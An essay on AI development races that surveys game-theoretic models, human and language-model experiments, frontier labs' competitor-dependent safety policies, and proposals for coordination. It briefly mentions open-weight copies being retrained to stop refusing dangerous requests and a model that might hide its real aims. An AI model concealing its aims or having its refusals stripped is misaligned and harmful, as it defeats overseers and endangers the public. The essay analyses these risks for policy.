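Hostility between teams makes a disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. For example, with the importance of skill (µ) at 4 and hostility (e) at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

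Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger increases when every team knows all the teams' skill levels. The most skilled team then always wins, but it has to cut safety far enough to stop the runner-up from overtaking it. Its safety level is the skill gap between the two teams divided by e. If e is 1 and the leader is only 0.1 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.1 and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

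AI companies test each other's models on the day of release, so the last column is closest to their situation, at least for public models. The exact percentages mean little because the theoretical model has one race, one winner and no courts, customers or regulators, and it assumes every precaution slows developers down. In practice, a bank may refuse to buy an AI model that leaks its data, so some safety work helps a company compete.

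*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a close race, the worst case in the previous model, can also be safer than one with a wider gap. In this paper's model, two states decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe, and an accident would hurt both. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is close behind, it cuts corners because taking that risk is its best chance of winning. If it then draws level, the danger to both states falls.

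Chinese developers are months behind American ones, and relations between the two governments are poor. These are roughly the conditions in which the laggard gambles. Export controls that keep China slightly behind could therefore be more dangerous than no controls, or than controls strict enough to prevent it from catching up. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for might be long enough to rule out catching up, but the present lead probably is not.

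Stafford and his co-authors also found that making a technology safer doesn't always reduce accidents. States that had been avoiding the riskiest version of a technology may start using it once it becomes a little safer, much as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. The extra use can cancel some or all of the safety improvement.

### Why the unsafe choice wins each round

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, turned the race into a game of many rounds between two developers. In the version they published a year later, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), the two developers share a market benefit, b, in proportion to their speed. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays a cost, c, for its precautions. An unsafe one moves s times as fast and pays nothing. With c = 1, b = 4 and s = 1.5, a developer earns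 the following in each round:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 4/2 − 1 = 1.0 | 4/2.5 − 1 = 0.6 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 4 × 1.5/2.5 = 2.4 | 4/2 = 2.0 |

In a single round, a developer earns 1.4 more by being unsafe than by being safe, whatever its rival does. Two unsafe developers also earn more than two safe ones, because both save the cost of precautions and neither gets ahead of the other.

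The reason for caution comes at the end of the race. The first developer to finish collects a large prize, but one that has taken risks may suffer a setback and lose everything. Suppose the prize is 100, the race is short enough for the prize to dwarf the income from each round, and a developer that is always unsafe has a 60 per cent chance of a setback. An unsafe developer finishes in two thirds of the time, so Han and colleagues count its winnings as worth 1.5 times as much. Each developer can then expect roughly this:

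| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 60 | 30 |

The developers are now in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each still does better by being unsafe, but both end up with 30 when they could have had 50.

When the risk of a setback is below 33 per cent (1 − 1/s), two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones. Above 78 per cent (1 − 1/(3s)), safe development spreads without regulation, because developers in the model imitate whoever is doing well. Between 33 and 78 per cent, both developers would do better if they were safe, but unsafe development still spreads. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation is useful in this middle range, has no effect above it and may do harm below it. When the prize is so distant that ordinary income matters more, safe developers do well even at a 60 per cent risk.

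The advice to leave developers alone below 33 per cent is hard to accept for AI. It is based only on what developers earn, but an accident with a frontier model could hurt millions of people outside the race.

### People play the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had people play this game online for money. They analysed the choices of 338 participants from about 172 pairs. Each participant ran an imaginary company and chose between safe and unsafe development, with payoffs of 1.0, 0.6, 2.4 and 2.0. A safe choice moved the company forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half.

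Each race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the average race lasted nine. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or each company won 50 if they were level. A winner that had acted unsafely could then lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which it had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

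With a maximum of 60 per cent, two players who always made safe choices could expect about 59 points each, while two who always made unsafe choices could expect about 27. With a maximum of 90 per cent, the unsafe pair could expect about 7 each. Participants still made many unsafe choices in every group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent were about as unsafe as people facing 60 per cent. People who preferred risky bets in a separate task were no more likely than others to choose unsafe development.

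The findings about competition come from a post hoc analysis of the data. The clearest is that a player's odds of making an unsafe choice were 80 to 90 per cent higher if a rival had just made one.

The effect of falling behind is much less certain. When both players had just made safe choices, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third in one analysis, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). In a nearly identical analysis, the increase was about a quarter and not significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, each step behind was associated with slightly lower odds of an unsafe choice. The evidence is therefore weaker than the study's title suggests, though the result is worth testing again.

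### Language models play it too

A month later, in *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first five rounds, people had made unsafe choices 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for one of Google's Gemini models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 made unsafe choices 22 and 33 per cent of the time.

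The averages don't show how differently the players made decisions. People's choices depended mainly on what the rival had just done, while GPT-5-nano's depended more on the distance between the companies. People also differed greatly from each other, but most of the models kept to a few patterns.

Small changes to the instructions could reverse a result. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was ahead, so falling behind appeared to make it less safe. When the instructions described its executive as someone who liked risk, it was unsafe 50 per cent of the time when last and 63 per cent when ahead.

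Pham and colleagues also checked whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the position after a move only 22 per cent of the time. Its mistakes show that a model can make plausible choices without keeping track of the race, but not that Claude or Gemini misunderstood the game, since the model was not one of the seven players.

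Neither experiment can show that competition makes developers careless, because every participant had a rival. Researchers would need to compare them with a group that developed the same technology without one. The games also made the danger clearer than it would be in reality. Players knew which choice was unsafe and how likely it was to go wrong, while engineers at a real company may disagree about both. A setback cost a player some money and hurt nobody else. Real companies also have safety staff who can object, and they can be punished by customers and courts.

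### Promises that depend on rivals

AI companies' policies are better evidence, and some explicitly mention competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangers the company tests for and what safeguards it requires. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

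OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so, publicly announce the change, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The reasoning behind the clause is sound but incomplete. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a weapon, ChatGPT prevents less harm by refusing to explain it. But if every company had this clause, each could relax its standards until it was only slightly more careful than the most careless developer. The condition about overall risk should limit this, but OpenAI's leaders decide whether the company has met it.

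Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

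Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. The policy concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises worthless.

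The version in force since July 2026 still contains a promise to delay, but the promise depends on what rivals do. It covers "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or that have doubled the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold its own back until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can show strong protections, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

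These promises don't cover the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The promise about a lead is also hard to trigger, because companies keep their best models private and Anthropic could seldom be sure it was ahead. METR found that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast on well-defined tasks, which suggests that the policy may matter soon, although the policy's own test is stricter.

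Companies have also shortened their testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI's safety reviews had become much shorter since GPT-4. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that testers got less than a week with one major model.

OpenAI explains that it now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needs automated tests that can keep up. These tests can do in an afternoon what once took people weeks, so a shorter review isn't necessarily worse. But automated tests check for known dangers, and people need time to find new ones.

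### Models held back

Companies sometimes resist competitive pressure. In August 2026 OpenAI tested Astra, a model it had not yet released, and could not rule out that it had "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards during development at that level, so the company slowed work on the model until the safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model over its hacking abilities.

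OpenAI soon announced a wider slowdown, following a breach at Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The Verge's *OpenAI hit the brakes. Now what?* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was still delaying its largest planned training run. The new safeguards also use a lot of computing power. TechSpot reports that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much as running the models.

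OpenAI did this while preparing to go public and competing closely with Anthropic. A few days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). So a developer can keep a written commitment even when doing so helps a rival.

But caution may not have been OpenAI's only motive. TechSpot questioned how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders influenced the decision, and a company about to sell shares has financial reasons to fear an accident. OpenAI has since released Astra, and its two-week pause was too short to show whether a company that stops alone falls behind its competitors.

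In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and for mandatory safety rules. That same weekend, the company described how it was using AI to speed up its own research (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Pachocki's call is compatible with that research if he thinks a slowdown works only when everyone joins.

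Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview is another example. In 2025 OpenAI also delayed its first open-weight model in years to allow more safety checks. In the clearest cases, Astra and Mythos, the danger was hacking, which testers can demonstrate by having a model break into a computer system. A company may find it harder to give up months of sales over a danger that nobody can demonstrate, such as a model that might be hiding its real aims.

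### Are fast followers safer?

A follower can learn from other developers' accidents. A company that read about the breach at Hugging Face could tighten its own security before its agents became as capable as OpenAI's. Defenders also get time to prepare, and may use the leader's model to fix weaknesses before a follower's model can exploit them. Both benefits depend on the leader telling others what went wrong, and leading companies now disclose less than they used to.

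However, a follower makes the leader hurry. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when skills are public and the race is close, a follower that halves the gap also halves the leader's safety level. Anthropic's policy has a similar effect, because the company promises to delay only while it leads, and the promise lapses once a competitor comes close. A careless follower could also give OpenAI grounds to use its clause about rivals.

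Followers may also copy a model's abilities without its protections. OpenAI can monitor customers who use its models over the internet and close the account of anyone planning an attack. A company that distils those models gets some of their abilities but none of this monitoring. If it then publishes the weights, anyone can run the model in private and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Moonshot's Kimi K3 could occasionally complete the same simulated network attack as Mythos, and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

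A follower probably adds little danger if it stays a year or more behind the leader and copies the leader's safeguards along with its methods. A follower that stays three months behind and publishes everything puts nearly as much pressure on the leader as another racer would, and leaves defenders little time to prepare.

### Reducing the pressure

The most direct remedy is an agreement to slow down together. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a letter asking governments and companies to jointly pace frontier development. In the same article, Nick Moës of The Future Society, a policy organisation, warned that OpenAI could be "replaced by Anthropic" if it slowed alone.

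The main objection is that the agreement would have to include China. All four companies are American, and Chinese developers could close a gap of a few months during a pause. Han and colleagues also note that governments have struggled to enforce treaties on climate change, timber and fisheries, where cheating is easier to see than in a data centre.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims. In their model, when teams know each other's skills and are fully hostile, going from five teams to two cuts the risk of disaster from 67 to 42 per cent. But a merger concentrates power, and concentration of power is one reason Katzke and Futerman think racing would defeat its own purpose.

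Each party to an agreement needs to be able to verify that the others are keeping it. Companies have taken first steps towards this; Anthropic's policy, for example, calls for outside experts to read its risk reports almost unredacted and to publish their comments. But an inspector who checks a company's precautions will usually also learn how capable its models are. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that rivals will take more risks if they find out that they are almost level. Inspectors could report only whether a company had met the agreed standard, but a suspicious government might not accept a bare yes or no.

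A leader can also use the time its lead gives it to work on safety, without needing anyone else to agree. Aschenbrenner wanted America to do this with a two-year lead, and Anthropic promises to do it with whatever significant lead it has. But the leader decides how large its lead is and when it has ended, so a company that fears a secret rival can always conclude that it has no time to spare. With a public lead of about three months, that conclusion might be correct.

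*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a trade between the leader and the laggard, and likens it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. For example, America might share medical AI with China if China gave up building systems that can improve themselves. Neither side needs a court to enforce the trade, because the leader can stop sharing if the laggard cheats.

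But Stafford and Trager find that when the prize for winning is large, the trade works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. The trade also requires a clear line between the dangerous technology and the rest. That line is hard to draw with general-purpose AI, because the same methods can improve a model's abilities in medicine, hacking and AI research.

Han and colleagues compare penalties for careless developers with rewards for careful ones. Penalties can stop unsafe development in the range where it harms everyone, but if they are too broad they also slow useful work. Rewards, such as sharing staff or knowledge with a careful developer, avoid this problem and can speed up safe work. But when the developers are Chinese and American, rewards would require each government to help a company in the other country move faster.
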